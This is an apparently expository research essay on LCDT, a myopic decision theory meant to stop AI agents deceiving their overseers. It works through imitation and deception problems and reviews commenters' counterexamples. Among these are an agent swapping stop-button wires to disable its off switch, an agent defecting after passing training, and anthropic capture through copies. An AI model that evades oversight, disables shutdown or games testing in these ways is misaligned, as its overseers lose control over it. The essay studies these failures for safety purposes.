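Hubinger concludes in the comments that an agent that starts using LCDT should never stop, because by LCDT's rules no self-modification achieves anything. If self-modification takes no effort, the agent is indifferent between modifying itself and not. Shimi and Hubinger assume that it will then choose the easiest option, which is to do nothing, although a small benefit that didn't depend on any later decision could lead it to modify itself.

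### The test problems

In these problems, the utility is the agent's own and not a training reward. Many of them involve imitation, and the simplest is called Imitation. A person chooses action *a* with probability 1/4 and action *b* with probability 3/4, and the agent gets a utility of 1 if it chooses the same action as the person. The agent should always choose *b*, which gives it an expected utility of 0.75.

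In Argmax HCH, the agent imitates HCH instead of one person. HCH is an idealised process in which a human answers questions by consulting simulated copies of the same human, who do the same. In the approval problems, the agent gets 1 for choosing the action that a person wants. In one version, the person sees the agent's action and decides whether to approve it. In the other, the environment directly compares the action with the one the person wants.

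| Problem | Answer wanted | CDT | LCDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | The person's likelier action | Right | Right |
| Imitation with self-modification | The same, without self-modifying | Right | Right |
| Approval, computed directly | The wanted action | Right | Right |
| Approval, given by a person | The wanted action | Right | Indifferent between actions |
| Approval with self-modification (both versions) | The wanted action, without self-modifying | Right | Doesn't self-modify, but indifferent between actions if a person gives the approval |
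| Argmax HCH | HCH's likeliest action | Right | Right |
| Argmax HCH with self-modification | The same, without self-modifying | Self-modifies | Right |
| Iterated Imitation | Match the person each time | Fails to match on purpose | Right |
| (N,M)-Deception | Always defect | Sometimes cooperates | Right |

In most of the self-modification problems, a CDT agent has no reason to change itself. The change could affect the outcome only through the agent's later decision, which will already be the best one by CDT's standards.

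Argmax HCH is different because self-modification can also change the agent's internal model of HCH. Suppose the model chooses *a* a quarter of the time and *b* the rest. An agent that imitates the model honestly can match it 75% of the time. If the agent could make the model always choose *b*, the agent would match it every time, so a CDT agent does this. The humans inside HCH count as agents, so an LCDT agent doesn't expect that it can change what they do.

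LCDT fails in the approval problem because of the same rule. The agent may know exactly which action the person wants, but it plans as if its action didn't affect the person's approval.

### Iterated Imitation

In this problem, the agent imitates a person *n* times. In each of the first *n* − 1 rounds, it knows what the person will do and gets a reward of 1 for a match. In the last round, it gets 2*n* for a match. If the agent matched in none of the earlier rounds, the person copies the agent in the last one, so a match is certain. Otherwise, the person chooses at random between the two actions.

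An agent that matches in every early round collects *n* − 1 and then has an even chance of 2*n*, so its expected total is (*n* − 1) + *n* = 2*n* − 1. An agent that deliberately fails in every early round gets 2*n*, which is 1 more. With three rounds, the totals are 5 and 6.

A CDT agent therefore fails on purpose, and so does an EDT agent. In the three-round game, it loses 1 in each of the first two rounds, but this raises the expected value of the last round from 3 to 6. Deceptive alignment follows the same pattern. Time-limited myopia wouldn't prevent the deliberate failures if all the rounds belonged to one episode, since the agent would then care about the final payoff too.

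In the first round, an LCDT agent cuts the arrows from its act to the person's final choice and to its own later choices. It therefore expects the same amount *K* from the later rounds whatever it does now, where *K* depends on its prior. Matching now is worth 1 + *K* and failing to match is worth *K*, so it matches. It reasons the same way in the second round. By the last round, it has matched twice and the person is choosing at random, so both actions are equally good. Shimi and Hubinger accept either action there.

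The agent gives up only 1 in total by playing this way, however many rounds there are. A much larger final prize wouldn't change LCDT's decision, since *K* would be larger but still the same for both actions.

### The (N,M)-Deception problem

The second deception problem adds uncertainty about whether the agent is in training or deployment. The agent goes through *N* training nodes, where an overseer checks its action, followed by *M* deployment nodes with no overseer. At each node it can cooperate or defect, but it can't tell the nodes apart and doesn't remember passing any. Defecting in training ends the process and gives the agent a utility of 1, while defecting in deployment gives it 4. If it cooperates, it moves on to the next node, and it gets 0 if it cooperates at every node.

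Let *c* be the agent's chance of cooperating at each node. It defects somewhere in training with probability 1 − *c*^N, and it gets through training but defects in deployment with probability *c*^N × (1 − *c*^M). Its expected utility is:

(1 − *c*^N) × 1 + *c*^N × (1 − *c*^M) × 4 = 1 + 3*c*^N − 4*c*^(N+M)

With one node of each kind, this is 1 + 3*c* − 4*c*². Always defecting yields 1 and always cooperating yields 0. The best policy is to cooperate with probability 3/8, which yields about 1.56.

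Shimi and Hubinger instead report that most analyses put the chance of defecting at 1/3. That is the answer to the absent-minded driver, the puzzle on which they based the problem. A driver wants to take the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether he has already passed the first. *the absent minded driver*, a forum post about the puzzle, gives his expected payoff as *p*² + 4(1 − *p*)*p*, where *p* is his chance of continuing at each exit. This is highest when *p* is 2/3, so he should leave with probability 1/3. But the payoffs are different from those in the deception problem:

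| | Absent-minded driver | Deception problem, one node of each kind |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves or defects at the first node | 0 | 1 |
| Leaves or defects at the second node | 4 | 4 |
| Passes both nodes | 1 | 0 |
| Best chance of leaving or defecting at each node | 1/3 | 5/8 |

The agent in the deception problem gets something for stopping early and nothing for continuing to the end, so it should stop more often. The corrected figure doesn't affect the argument that CDT fails to defect every time.

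### What CDT recommends to a forgetful agent

Shimi and Hubinger call the analysis of CDT in this problem difficult, and the example of the absent-minded driver shows why. According to the reference entry *absentminded driver*, the driver's two decisions are correlated only because of his poor memory, not because of an outside predictor. He chooses one probability for both exits when he plans the trip, but when he reaches an exit, he may think he should change that probability.

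Suppose he has planned to continue with probability 2/3. On average he then reaches the second exit 2/3 as often as the first, so when he finds himself at an exit, he may assign a probability of 3/5 to its being the first. If he now picks a new *p* and assumes that he will use it at any later exit too, his expected payoff is

3/5 × (4*p* − 3*p*²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3*p*)

which is highest when *p* is 1/3. He seems to have a reason to abandon his plan even though he has learned nothing unexpected.

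The economists Piccione and Rubinstein introduced the puzzle in 1997 and saw this as a paradox. Aumann, Hart and Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the driver has different things to consider when he plans and when he acts, but that a careful analysis finds no inconsistency. For example, the driver can treat only his present choice as open and assume that he will follow the plan at the other exit. If he continues, he expects 2 if this is the first exit and 1 if it is the second. If he leaves, he gets 0 at the first exit and 4 at the second. Weighted by the chance of being at each exit, both choices average 1.6, so he has no reason to depart from the plan.

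*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this test to define a CDT equilibrium, which is a policy the agent can't gain by deviating from just once while following it everywhere else. Earlier work had shown that this is the same as a first-order optimum, a policy at which no small change in the probabilities produces an immediate improvement.

The 5/8 policy passes the test because an agent that follows it expects the same payoff from defecting as from cooperating. The agent thinks it is in training with probability 8/11 and in deployment with probability 3/11, so it expects 8/11 × 1 + 3/11 × 4 = 20/11 from defecting. Cooperating earns nothing in deployment, but in training it lets the agent reach deployment, where it defects with probability 5/8, so the agent expects 8/11 × 5/8 × 4 = 20/11. No other policy passes with these payoffs and one node of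 each kind, so a CDT agent gets through training 3/8 of the time. It then defects in deployment 5/8 of the time, so the chance that a bad goal goes undetected and causes harm is 3/8 × 5/8 = 15/64, or about 23%.

For other numbers of nodes, the best policy satisfies

*c*^M = 3N / (4(N + M))

With 100 nodes of each kind, the agent defects at each node only about 1% of the time, but its overall chance of getting through training and then defecting is still 15/64. The formula implies that the best chance of defecting at each node is small when there are many more deployment nodes than training nodes. With one training node and 100 deployment nodes, it is only about 5%, because the agent has to get past the overseer just once and then has 100 opportunities to defect. The agent succeeds about 95% of the time. Shimi and Hubinger suggest instead that a CDT agent's chance of defecting at each node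 might approach 1 in such cases, but the best chance is at most 5/8 for any numbers of nodes.

CDT can also endorse always defecting, the answer that Shimi and Hubinger want, but only weakly. If there are at least two training nodes and the agent expects to defect wherever it is, cooperating once would just take it to another training node, where it would defect and get the same 1. It therefore has no reason to deviate. Cooper and colleagues likewise note that CDT may endorse more than one policy in the same problem. A developer couldn't rely on a CDT agent to choose always defecting.

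### Why LCDT always defects

During training, the LCDT agent's action affects the outcome only through the overseer. The overseer is an agent, so the LCDT agent cuts the arrow into the overseer's decision and is indifferent between cooperating and defecting during training.

In deployment, no overseer stands between its action and its utility. If it defects, it gets 4. If it cooperates, it gets 4 only if it defects at some later node, and it can't influence those later decisions. Let *k* be the chance of cooperating that its prior gives to each of them. At a deployment node with *m* more nodes after it, defecting is better by

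4 − 4(1 − *k*^m) = 4*k*^m

This is never negative, and it is 4 at the last node for any *k*. The agent doesn't know which node it is at, so it averages over them. Defecting gains it nothing in training but something in deployment, so it defects as long as it gives deployment some weight.

The prior therefore affects how much the agent expects to gain by defecting, but it affects whether the agent defects in only one case. If the agent were certain that it would defect everywhere, it would conclude that it was at the first training node, since it could never have got further, and it would be indifferent between cooperating and defecting. So the prior has to leave some chance of cooperation, even though the agent never actually cooperates.

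Shimi and Hubinger accept that a truly aligned AI would always cooperate, but the payoffs in this problem describe an agent that already has a bad goal. They want such an agent to always defect, because if it defects at the first training node, its developers see the problem while they can still correct it. In the comments, Hubinger says the aim is an agent that defects in deployment if and only if it defects in training. Developers could then adjust it until it behaved well in training and not be surprised later. LCDT doesn't provide the correction, and one defender of the theory admitted in the comments that they didn't know what developers should do once training had revealed a bad goal.

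Tewolde and colleagues study very similar problems with a different aim. In their simulation problems, a tester may run an agent in simulation several times before deploying it, and the agent can't tell the simulations from reality. In one example, a misaligned agent gets 10 for acting badly in deployment, 1 for acting well there, and nothing if the tester catches it acting badly in simulation. The tester runs a simulation with probability 4/5 and, if the agent passes, a second one with the same probability. If *c* is the agent's chance of acting well each time, its expected utility is

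(0.2 + 0.16*c* + 0.64*c*²) × (10 − 9*c*)

where the first factor is its chance of reaching deployment. The best policy for the agent is to act well about 55% of the time.

Tewolde and colleagues see two benefits in such testing. It screens out misaligned agents and also disciplines them, because an agent that may be under test has a reason to behave well even when it isn't. An LCDT agent would act badly every time if its graph marked the tester as an agent. Screening would then work as well as possible, since a single simulation would catch the agent. But testing would no longer discipline the agent, which would certainly act badly in the one case in five where the tester ran no simulation. Developers who use LCDT therefore have to test every agent before deploying it, whereas occasional tests can restrain a CDT agent somewhat.

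### Variants that Shimi and Hubinger rejected

Shimi and Hubinger first planned to describe myopia by collecting many myopic decision theories. They found LCDT much stronger than the other candidates, which they kept only as a list of failures.

LCDT[N] lets the agent's influence pass through *N* other decisions before cutting it off. LCDT[0] is ordinary LCDT, and as *N* grows the theory approaches CDT. Even LCDT[1] brings back most of CDT's problems. An agent using it self-modifies in every problem that allows this except Imitation, and fails on purpose in Iterated Imitation. It also doesn't always defect in the deception problem, because it thinks its action affects what the overseer does.

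Symmetric CDT cuts the links between all decisions, including those between two other agents. An agent that uses it plans as if everyone else were using LCDT too. It therefore can't predict groups of people who respond to each other, such as the simulated humans in HCH, who ask each other questions and use the answers.

The last two variants replace the prior with a worst-case assumption. A Nash LCDT agent makes the same cuts as an LCDT agent, then assumes that the decisions it can't influence will be the worst possible ones for it. If the agent has to match another person's choice between two actions, the worst that person can do without seeing the agent's choice is to pick at random. The agent therefore expects 1/2 from either action and has no reason to prefer one. A Nash CDT agent makes no cuts and assumes that others will see what it does and respond in the way that is worst for it.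 In the same game, the other person would always pick the opposite action, so the agent would expect 0 from either action.

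## Where LCDT's guarantee fails

An LCDT agent sees no benefit in changing what another agent decides, as long as its causal graph marks that decision as an agent's. But it can still plan ahead, and its actions can do harm. Shimi and Hubinger acknowledged some gaps in this guarantee when they proposed the theory, and readers pointed out more in the comments. One gap lets the agent cooperate with its later selves again. Others let it work around people, or hurt them without taking the consequences into account.

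### Relying on a later self

In the earlier paperclip factory example, an LCDT agent starts building if it thinks it is likely enough to finish the job later. Shimi and Hubinger describe this as the agent working acausally with its future self. An EDT agent in the button problem also relies on an agent it can't influence, but what it expects of that agent changes with its own choice. The LCDT agent's expectation of its future self stays the same whatever it chooses now, and may already be high enough to make starting worthwhile.

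Shimi and Hubinger add that this takes a very specific prior, in which the agent strongly believes it will take the later action. That is true of long plans. Suppose a plan has *n* steps that each cost 1, and it pays *V* only if the agent takes them all. The agent treats the cost of its later steps as fixed, so it takes the first step if

*k*^(n−1) × *V* > 1

where *k* is the chance it gives to taking each later step. For a ten-step plan, *V* has to be above 512 if *k* is 1/2, but only above about 2.6 if *k* is 0.9. The factory needed a *k* of just over 1/5, which is hardly a strong belief. And if the agent estimated *k* from its own record, every plan it finished would make it more willing to start the next one.

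The same agent refuses to fail on purpose in Iterated Imitation, where failing early also brings a later benefit. That benefit depends on a person reacting to the agent's earlier choices, and the agent cuts the arrow into that person's decision. But no one's decision comes between the agent's first step and a half-built factory. If the plan required persuading an official to grant a permit, the agent would expect the same decision whatever it did and would see no point in trying, but it could go ahead with a plan that needed only machines and software.

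This limits the danger, since a deceptively aligned agent's plan depends on its developers deciding to keep and deploy it. But an agent could still gather computing power now for its later selves to use. Shimi and Hubinger say a good first step towards ruling out such plans would be working out which priors lead to them. Developers could also combine LCDT with a utility that counts only the current episode. The agent would then have no reason to build a factory that would be useful only after the episode, though it could still carry out long plans within it.

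### The rewired buttons

Joe Collman, a commenter on *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, noticed that an agent can change the effect of a person's decision without changing the decision itself. For example, if a person is about to press one of two buttons, the agent can swap the wires so that each button does what the other used to do. The person then presses the same button they would have pressed anyway, but gets the opposite result. In the causal graph, the person's choice and the agent's action both have arrows into the state of the buttons. The LCDT agent cuts only arrows into the person's choice, so it can still predict what rewiring would achieve.

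For example, button A might stop an AI system and button B let it continue. The system assigns probability 0.8 to its overseer pressing A. Continuing has a payoff of 10, and swapping the buttons' wires reduces its payoff by 1. Its expected payoff is 0.2 × 10 = 2 if it leaves the wires alone and 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 if it swaps them, so it swaps them.

A CDT agent would also consider that an overseer who noticed the swap would press B instead, so it might go to the trouble of hiding the wiring. The LCDT agent wouldn't, because it thinks the overseer's choice is fixed. This makes it more open than the CDT agent, but it is just as willing to disable its off switch.

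Shimi replied that he hadn't thought of this case. His first reaction was to call it "myopic defection" instead of deception, because the agent has no reason to hide what it has done and developers could catch it in training. Collman agreed that it seemed a somewhat different issue, but he had already pointed out a problem with relying on training. If developers correct the agent each time they notice this kind of interference, only the interference they don't notice will remain. Interference can be hard to see even if the agent isn't trying to hide it.

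Developers could try to close the gap by having the agent ignore its influence on anything downstream of another agent's decision. But this would probably limit the agent too much. The results of most useful work also depend on other agents' choices, so the agent would think it could do little.

### A thousand copies

Another commenter, who credited James Lucassen with the idea, described how an outsider could control an LCDT agent. The outsider runs 1,000 copies of the agent and rewards each one for taking an action the outsider favours. If the agent thinks it is probably one of the copies, it may take that action, which is a case of anthropic capture. LCDT would block the scheme if the outsider read each copy's output and then chose the reward, because the agent would cut the arrow from its act to that choice. But the outsider can instead have a very simple program check what each copy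 did and give the rewards. The commenter thought such a program surely wouldn't count as an agent, in which case the LCDT agent cuts nothing between its act and the reward.

The commenter added that this could undo LCDT's success in the (N,M)-Deception problem, where an LCDT agent always defects and can gain at most 4 by doing so. Suppose the copies face what looks like the same choice, and the program gives each of them a reward *r* for cooperating. An agent that considers itself equally likely to be the original or any of the copies will cooperate if 1,000*r* is greater than 4, so a reward of just over 0.004 is enough. It then gets through training without revealing its bad goal. It would cooperate in deployment too, but it could act on the goal later if something convinced it that it was the original.

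Neither Shimi nor Hubinger replied to this comment. The commenter suggested giving the agent better beliefs about where it is, which ordinary training might already do for some models, or using a different decision theory. Cutting more arrows wouldn't help much, because the agent's mistake (if it is one) is about which agent it is. An LCDT agent that correctly and confidently believed it was the original would ignore the copies.

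### People modelled as machinery

LCDT needs a graph that labels which nodes are agents' decisions. Shimi and Hubinger say that all its guarantees disappear without these labels. In their example, an LCDT agent models a person in terms of low-level parts, none of which is itself an agent, and so would be willing to deceive that person.

In the earlier example of a reviewer, an LCDT agent leaves the flaw in its program visible because the graph marks the reviewer's decision. Suppose the graph instead contains the light from the screen, the activity of the reviewer's nerve cells and the movement of a finger on a mouse. This graph has no marked decision, so the agent cuts no links. Like a CDT agent, it expects 8 from hiding the flaw and 2 from leaving it visible, so it hides the flaw.

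A commenter with the username eg expected capable systems to find such loopholes. An agent might believe it could never influence an agent, but still find inputs to "deterministic biological neural nets" that would lead to what it wanted. It might also believe it couldn't influence its future self, but see a benefit in changing a few logic gates in its processor. The commenter suspected that LCDT would stop working above some level of intelligence, because influencing agents is such a natural concept to learn.

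Shimi thought it helped LCDT that the idea was natural, because LCDT needs a model that either identifies agents accurately or overcounts them. He wanted the system to detect when it was splitting an agent into parts and keep treating the whole as something it couldn't influence. He did not say how to achieve this.

The commenter also imagined an agent that notices people did *Y* in 90% of cases when similar agents did *X*, and acts on that statistic. Shimi answered that this assumes an imperfect version of LCDT, because the agent can learn the pattern but removes the connection before it decides. This reply seems right for statistics about marked decisions, but it doesn't address the case where the agent models a person as nerve cells.

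Marking only some of the people in the graph can still be useful. Suppose an assistant summarises the AI's work for the reviewer, and the graph marks the reviewer but not the assistant. The agent may see that it can mislead the assistant, but the path from the assistant leads to the reviewer's decision, where the agent cuts it. An unmarked person matters only if their behaviour can affect the agent's utility without passing through a marked decision. Koen Holtman similarly said in the comments that even imperfect identification of decisions would suppress some forms of manipulation. He also warned that a single node in a learned model may represent a huge part of the surroundings, including people, vases and conveyor belts. Someone would have to split such a node before marking the people in it.

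Shimi and Hubinger suggest a few ways to get the marks. A large language model may learn the concept of an agent by default, because so much of its training text uses that concept. Developers could also teach a system to imitate how people attribute beliefs and goals to things. People tend to see too many agents, so this would make the marks cautious. Shimi and Hubinger were also considering a move from causal graphs to finite factored sets, a different mathematical framework that they hoped would help infer such features, but they hadn't yet examined it in detail.

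But extra marks make the agent less capable. If it marked a lift as an agent, it wouldn't expect pressing the call button to bring the lift. Training that rewards success could therefore favour graphs with few marks, and with no marks, LCDT would be the same as CDT.

### The burnt kite

Steven Byrnes asked what an LCDT agent should assume when its action changes which options a person will have. Collman illustrated the question with a person flying a kite, who can move it left, move it right or gesticulate angrily. The agent can either say that it's a lovely day or burn the kite.

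Suppose the agent's prior gives a 10% chance to burning the kite. It then expects the person to have all three options with probability 0.9, and only the angry gestures with probability 0.1. If the person picks among the available options at random, the agent expects them to move the kite with probability 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6. An LCDT agent keeps this forecast whatever it does. But burning the kite affects it directly, not through anyone else's decision, so an agent that burns the kite expects it to be gone. It then predicts a 60% chance that the person will move a kite that no longer exists.

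Collman argued that this would happen all the time, because almost any act with consequences changes some agent's later options. The agent must then either believe that its acts do nothing or plan with a model that contradicts itself. Hubinger accepted the contradiction: "I feel pretty willing to bite the bullet on this." He noted that it arises only when the agent decides, not when it learns.

Shimi denied that the model was incoherent. He said the agent first uses everything it knows to draw the graph, then cuts the arrows and decides using only what is left, so it no longer has access to the knowledge that would show the cuts are false. Holtman said the edited graph would predict that the person mimes flying a kite, perhaps holding a rope with nothing on the end. He pointed out that a causal model with such oddities still scores every action, but the scores may be bad, partly because the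 agent would be applying what it had learned about people to situations unlike any it had learned from.

Collman later explained that by "incoherent" he meant only that the model matched no possible real world, and he agreed that it was coherent on its own terms. This largely settled the dispute about the word. His remaining worry was the one Holtman had described, that a bad model would lead to bad decisions.

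His example of a bad decision was an agent deleting itself to free up disk space. Suppose the space is worth 1 to the agent and the work it will do later is worth 100. It believes its later decisions will be the same whatever it does now, so it expects 101 if it deletes itself and 100 if it doesn't. The agent's choice also depends on which of two graphs someone draws for the same situation. If an arrow runs straight from deletion to available disk space, deletion looks useful. If the arrow first passes through the size of the agent's future self, and the cuts hold that size fixed, deletion frees no space and looks pointless.

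An LCDT agent may accept any amount of harm to other agents in return for a tiny gain elsewhere. This is worse in one respect than ordinary indifference, because a CDT agent that cared nothing for people would still have a reason not to injure those whose work it needed. An LCDT agent lacks that reason, because it expects to get the same work from them even if it injures them.

Hubinger called the disk example "totally fine". LCDT is meant to produce an agent that never deceives, and he didn't claim that the agent would be aligned. If it is going to delete itself, it will do so in training, where developers can see the fault and correct it. Collman accepted that LCDT would prevent deception, but he asked how developers would find an agent that behaved well when almost any goal in almost any environment would lead to such side effects. Hubinger answered that the agent could imitate HCH. Shimi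 similarly said that simulating something doesn't require changing anyone's options.

Hubinger's appeal to training works well against an agent that is waiting for an opportunity, since LCDT removes the reason to wait. It works less well against faults that appear only in certain circumstances. If the disk was never full during training, the agent would have had no reason to delete itself, so the first deletion would surprise developers in deployment even though the agent hadn't deceived them. Training would also miss harm to people in situations that developers didn't think to include.

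To avoid the contradiction, Collman also proposed adding a node directly after the agent's act to represent the act's effects on other agents' options. Every other effect would pass through that node. The agent would treat the node as part of an agent and cut the arrow from its act to the node. It would then predict that the match fails to burn the kite, so its beliefs would be consistent. But it would also think that most of its acts achieved almost nothing, and Collman wasn't sure that such an agent could do anything useful.

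### What more formal methods would repair

Researchers have developed several related methods for controlling an agent's incentives by editing a causal model. In the comments on LCDT, Holtman compared it with his own work on counterfactual planning. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) gives a general method for training an agent to ignore certain effects of its actions. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test for which parts of a system are agents. Nobody designed these methods to repair LCDT, so most of the entries below are inferences from how the methods work.

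| Problem | Holtman's own planning designs | Farquhar and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relying on a later self | Depends on what the developers have the agent assume about its later behaviour | Remains | Remains |
| Rewired buttons | Remains | Solved if developers list the wiring as off limits | Solved only if the wiring counts as part of an agent |
| A thousand copies | Remains | Remains | Solved only if the reward program counts as part of an agent |
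| People modelled as machinery | Remains | Partly solved | Partly solved |
| The burnt kite | Mostly solved | Better defined, but side effects remain | Remains |

### Influence diagrams and counterfactual planning

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph whose nodes represent the agent's actions, its utility and everything else. Researchers use these diagrams to find what an agent has an incentive to control. In a diagram with one decision, the agent can have an incentive to control a variable only if a path of arrows leads from its action through that variable to its utility. A CDT agent can have an incentive to control the reviewer's verdict because such a path exists. LCDT removes this incentive by deleting the arrow into the verdict.

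Holtman showed that one can express LCDT in this framework. He calls the edited copy of the agent's model the planning world. Shimi and Hubinger had wondered whether the resulting indifference was related to an earlier corrigibility proposal that makes an agent indifferent to attempts to shut it down. Holtman replied that it definitely was.

Putting LCDT in this form showed what its definition leaves open, including where the accurate model comes from and how to identify the decisions in it. Holtman also suggested a simpler edit. Developers could keep the arrows into later decisions, cut the arrows out of them, and add new nodes that predict those decisions from earlier events. He found this easier to picture than averaging over a prior, but the agent's forecast of those decisions still wouldn't depend on its own action.

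Holtman's own designs instead change the software that runs on the agent's computer in the planning world, and keep the physical surroundings the same as in the real one. This is much less odd than a person flying a kite that has burned, because a computer really could run another program. It also lets developers choose what the agent assumes about its later behaviour. If the other program did nothing, the agent would see no point in starting a factory that it would have to finish. But people in this planning world could still react to what the agent did, so it might still have a reason to manipulate them.

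Holtman also doubted that LCDT would remove every reason to deceive. In his example of a penalty kick, an agent that usually kicks left might kick right because the goalkeeper expects a kick to the left. He conceded that LCDT cuts no arrows in a single kick. In a series of kicks, a CDT agent might waste early shots to mislead the goalkeeper about later ones. An LCDT agent wouldn't, because it would cut the arrows from its early kicks to the later dives, but it would still take advantage of whatever the goalkeeper expected. Shimi didn't regard this as deception, since the kick reveals what the agent wants.

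According to Holtman, LCDT's usefulness depends on where the reward comes from. If a person in the environment gives the reward, the agent thinks its actions can't affect the reward, so all behaviour looks equally good to it. If a sensor gives the reward, and the graph doesn't mark the sensor as an agent, LCDT may work very well, because the agent can pursue the reward with much less reason to manipulate bystanders. Holtman concluded that LCDT is a useful but imperfect safety measure, about as good at suppressing deception as time-limited myopia or giving very little weight to future rewards.

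### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world delicate when developers find it hard to say what they want for it and an agent acting deliberately could easily do harm there. The preferences of a recommendation system's users are an example. The system can score well by making its users more predictable, and nobody wants to write a reward function that specifies which preferences users ought to have. Farquhar and colleagues therefore train the agent to pursue only effects on its reward that don't pass through the delicate part.

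To do this, developers choose a default action *ā*. Let *Z* be the delicate part, and let *Z* with a subscript be the state it would reach after a given action. The two objectives are then:

Ordinary objective: *U*(*a*, *Z*ₐ)

Path-specific objective: *U*(*a*, *Z*_ā)

The agent takes into account what action *a* does to everything else, but assumes that the delicate part develops as it would have after the default action. In the reviewer example, the delicate part is the reviewer's verdict, and leaving the flaw visible can be the default. The agent therefore assumes that the reviewer approves with probability 0.2 whether or not the flaw is hidden, so hiding it is worth 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 and leaving it visible is worth 2. The agent leaves it visible, as an LCDT agent would. The default action serves the same purpose as LCDT's prior over the present act, and developers can choose the default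 directly.

The delicate part doesn't have to be an agent, which helps with the rewired buttons. Farquhar and colleagues include the physical machinery that implements a reward function among their examples. Developers could also list the wiring of a stop button, and the agent would calculate that swapping the wires lowers its utility by 1 and changes nothing else. They could list the relevant parts of a person too, even if the agent's model didn't recognise a person there. But they would still need a model that separates the delicate parts from the rest, and they would have to think of everything that belonged on the list.

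The method doesn't stop the agent from relying on its later self. The agent predicts the effects of an act by assuming it will follow the policy it expects to have in future, and that policy can respond to what it does now. If the policy would finish a half-built factory, the agent has a reason to start one. The 1,000 copies also remain a problem, because a simple program can reward them.

The burnt kite problem also remains, though the definition at least specifies exactly what the agent should assume. If the flyer's behaviour is delicate and doing nothing is the default, the agent assumes that the kite is burnt but the flyer behaves as if it were intact, a combination nobody can set up in an experiment. Farquhar and colleagues note that, apart from effects over a single time step, experiments can't identify the path-specific effects they need. The agent has to calculate these effects in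 a model, and will get them wrong if the model is wrong.

They also say that the agent may still affect the delicate part systematically as a side effect. Their method is safe only if that part is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare this to a puzzle box that comes apart when pressed in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that people's political beliefs might be stable, since most people can think for themselves while others try to influence them from many directions. A kite near an agent with matches is not stable. Proving that a system is stable is an open problem, and it applies to LCDT too. LCDT's developers can hope to notice harmful side effects during training, but under the theory the agent has no reason to avoid them.

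### A test for agents

Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. In one of their examples, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right square with probability 0.9 and in the left square with probability 0.1. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way.

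If a mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it goes left, the probability is 0.3. Suppose an experimenter then puts the cheese mostly on the left for many rounds. A mouse that learns from earlier rounds will start going left, so it counts as an agent. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe got wider.

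The test uses a graph in which each variable has a second node for the mechanism behind it, the same kind of graph that MacDermott and colleagues later used to compare decision theories. Experimenters change one mechanism at a time and see which others respond. One of Kenton and colleagues' algorithms builds the graph from these experiments, and another uses the graph to identify which variables are decisions and which are the goals those decisions serve. Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithms are correct under certain assumptions. The algorithms could give an LCDT agent its marks without anyone supplying them by hand.

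The test is based on behaviour, so it could reveal an agent that a model describes only in physical terms. Suppose experimenters changed what approving a program leads to, and told the reviewer. If the finger on the mouse then moved differently, its movements would count as decisions, however they were labelled in the model. Kenton and colleagues say their method reliably classifies people as agents, partly because it's easy to tell people about a change. It also avoids a weakness of an earlier definition, which treats a system as an agent if its behaviour can be described briefly in terms of a goal, and so could count the rock as one.

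But the experimenters must already have chosen the variables and be able to measure and change them. In a model with billions of nerve cells and no variable for the finger's movement, they might not know what to measure or change. Experiments on real people would also be slow and sometimes unethical. Kenton and colleagues see the most promise in settings where experiments are easy to run, such as software simulations.

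Their definition has an awkward consequence for LCDT. A thermostat isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if someone changed the heater to cool the room. But the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning. The training process adapts, but the finished policy generally doesn't, because its parameters no longer change.

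If LCDT's marks covered only things that adapt by themselves, they would include a system that changed its behaviour when told about new consequences, as a person does. But they would leave out many automated overseers, and perhaps the agent's own later decisions once training had ended. The agent could then have a reason to deceive a fixed monitoring program or to set things up for its future self. If the marks also took account of how things came to exist, they would cover these cases, and even the program that rewards the 1,000 copies, because its author would have written a different one to get a different result. But the same reasoning applies to the wiring of a stop button, the sensor in Holtman's example and any reward program the developers write themselves. An agent that treated all of these as decisions would be harder to misuse, but it would also believe that nothing it did could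 affect its own reward.

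## What an LCDT agent could be used for

An LCDT agent has no reason to deceive people because it plans as if it couldn't affect anyone's decisions. The same assumption makes it useless for much ordinary work. Shimi and Hubinger acknowledge in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* that such an agent can't even ask a person to open a door. It expects the person to do the same thing whether or not it asks, so it says nothing if asking takes any effort.

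The two approval problems show that the loss depends on whether the person gives the approval or the environment works it out directly. Suppose the person wants *a* and not *b*, approval is worth 1, and the agent's prior gives each of its own actions a probability of one half. The table shows the agent's expected utility for each source of approval.

| | Choose *a* | Choose *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Person approves or rejects, CDT | 1 | 0 |
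| Person approves or rejects, LCDT | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Environment compares directly, CDT or LCDT | 1 | 0 |

Direct comparison avoids the LCDT agent's indifference, but it requires a measure that already captures what the person wants. If developers used a learned model of the person as that measure, the LCDT agent's graph might mark the model as an agent, and the LCDT agent would be indifferent again. If the graph treated the model as a machine, the LCDT agent would have a reason to fool it.

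### Imitating a trustworthy process

Shimi and Hubinger therefore propose using LCDT agents only for imitation. Their main candidate for what to imitate is HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". A person in HCH who had to plan a city's flood defences might ask one simulated copy of themselves how rainfall will change and another what the drains can carry, then combine their answers.

Nobody could run this process in full. If each person consulted ten copies and the consultations went ten levels deep, answering a single question would require simulating more than 11 billion people. An imitator would have to work out HCH's answer with less computation.

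LCDT permits this because HCH's answer doesn't depend on the imitator's, so the agent has nothing to cut.

A reader asked how such an agent could be myopic, since imitating HCH means considering the same long-term consequences that HCH would. Shimi replied by distinguishing the simulator from what it simulates. To predict HCH's flood plan, the agent may have to reason about thirty years of rainfall. But its utility depends on matching HCH's answer, not on whether the city later floods.

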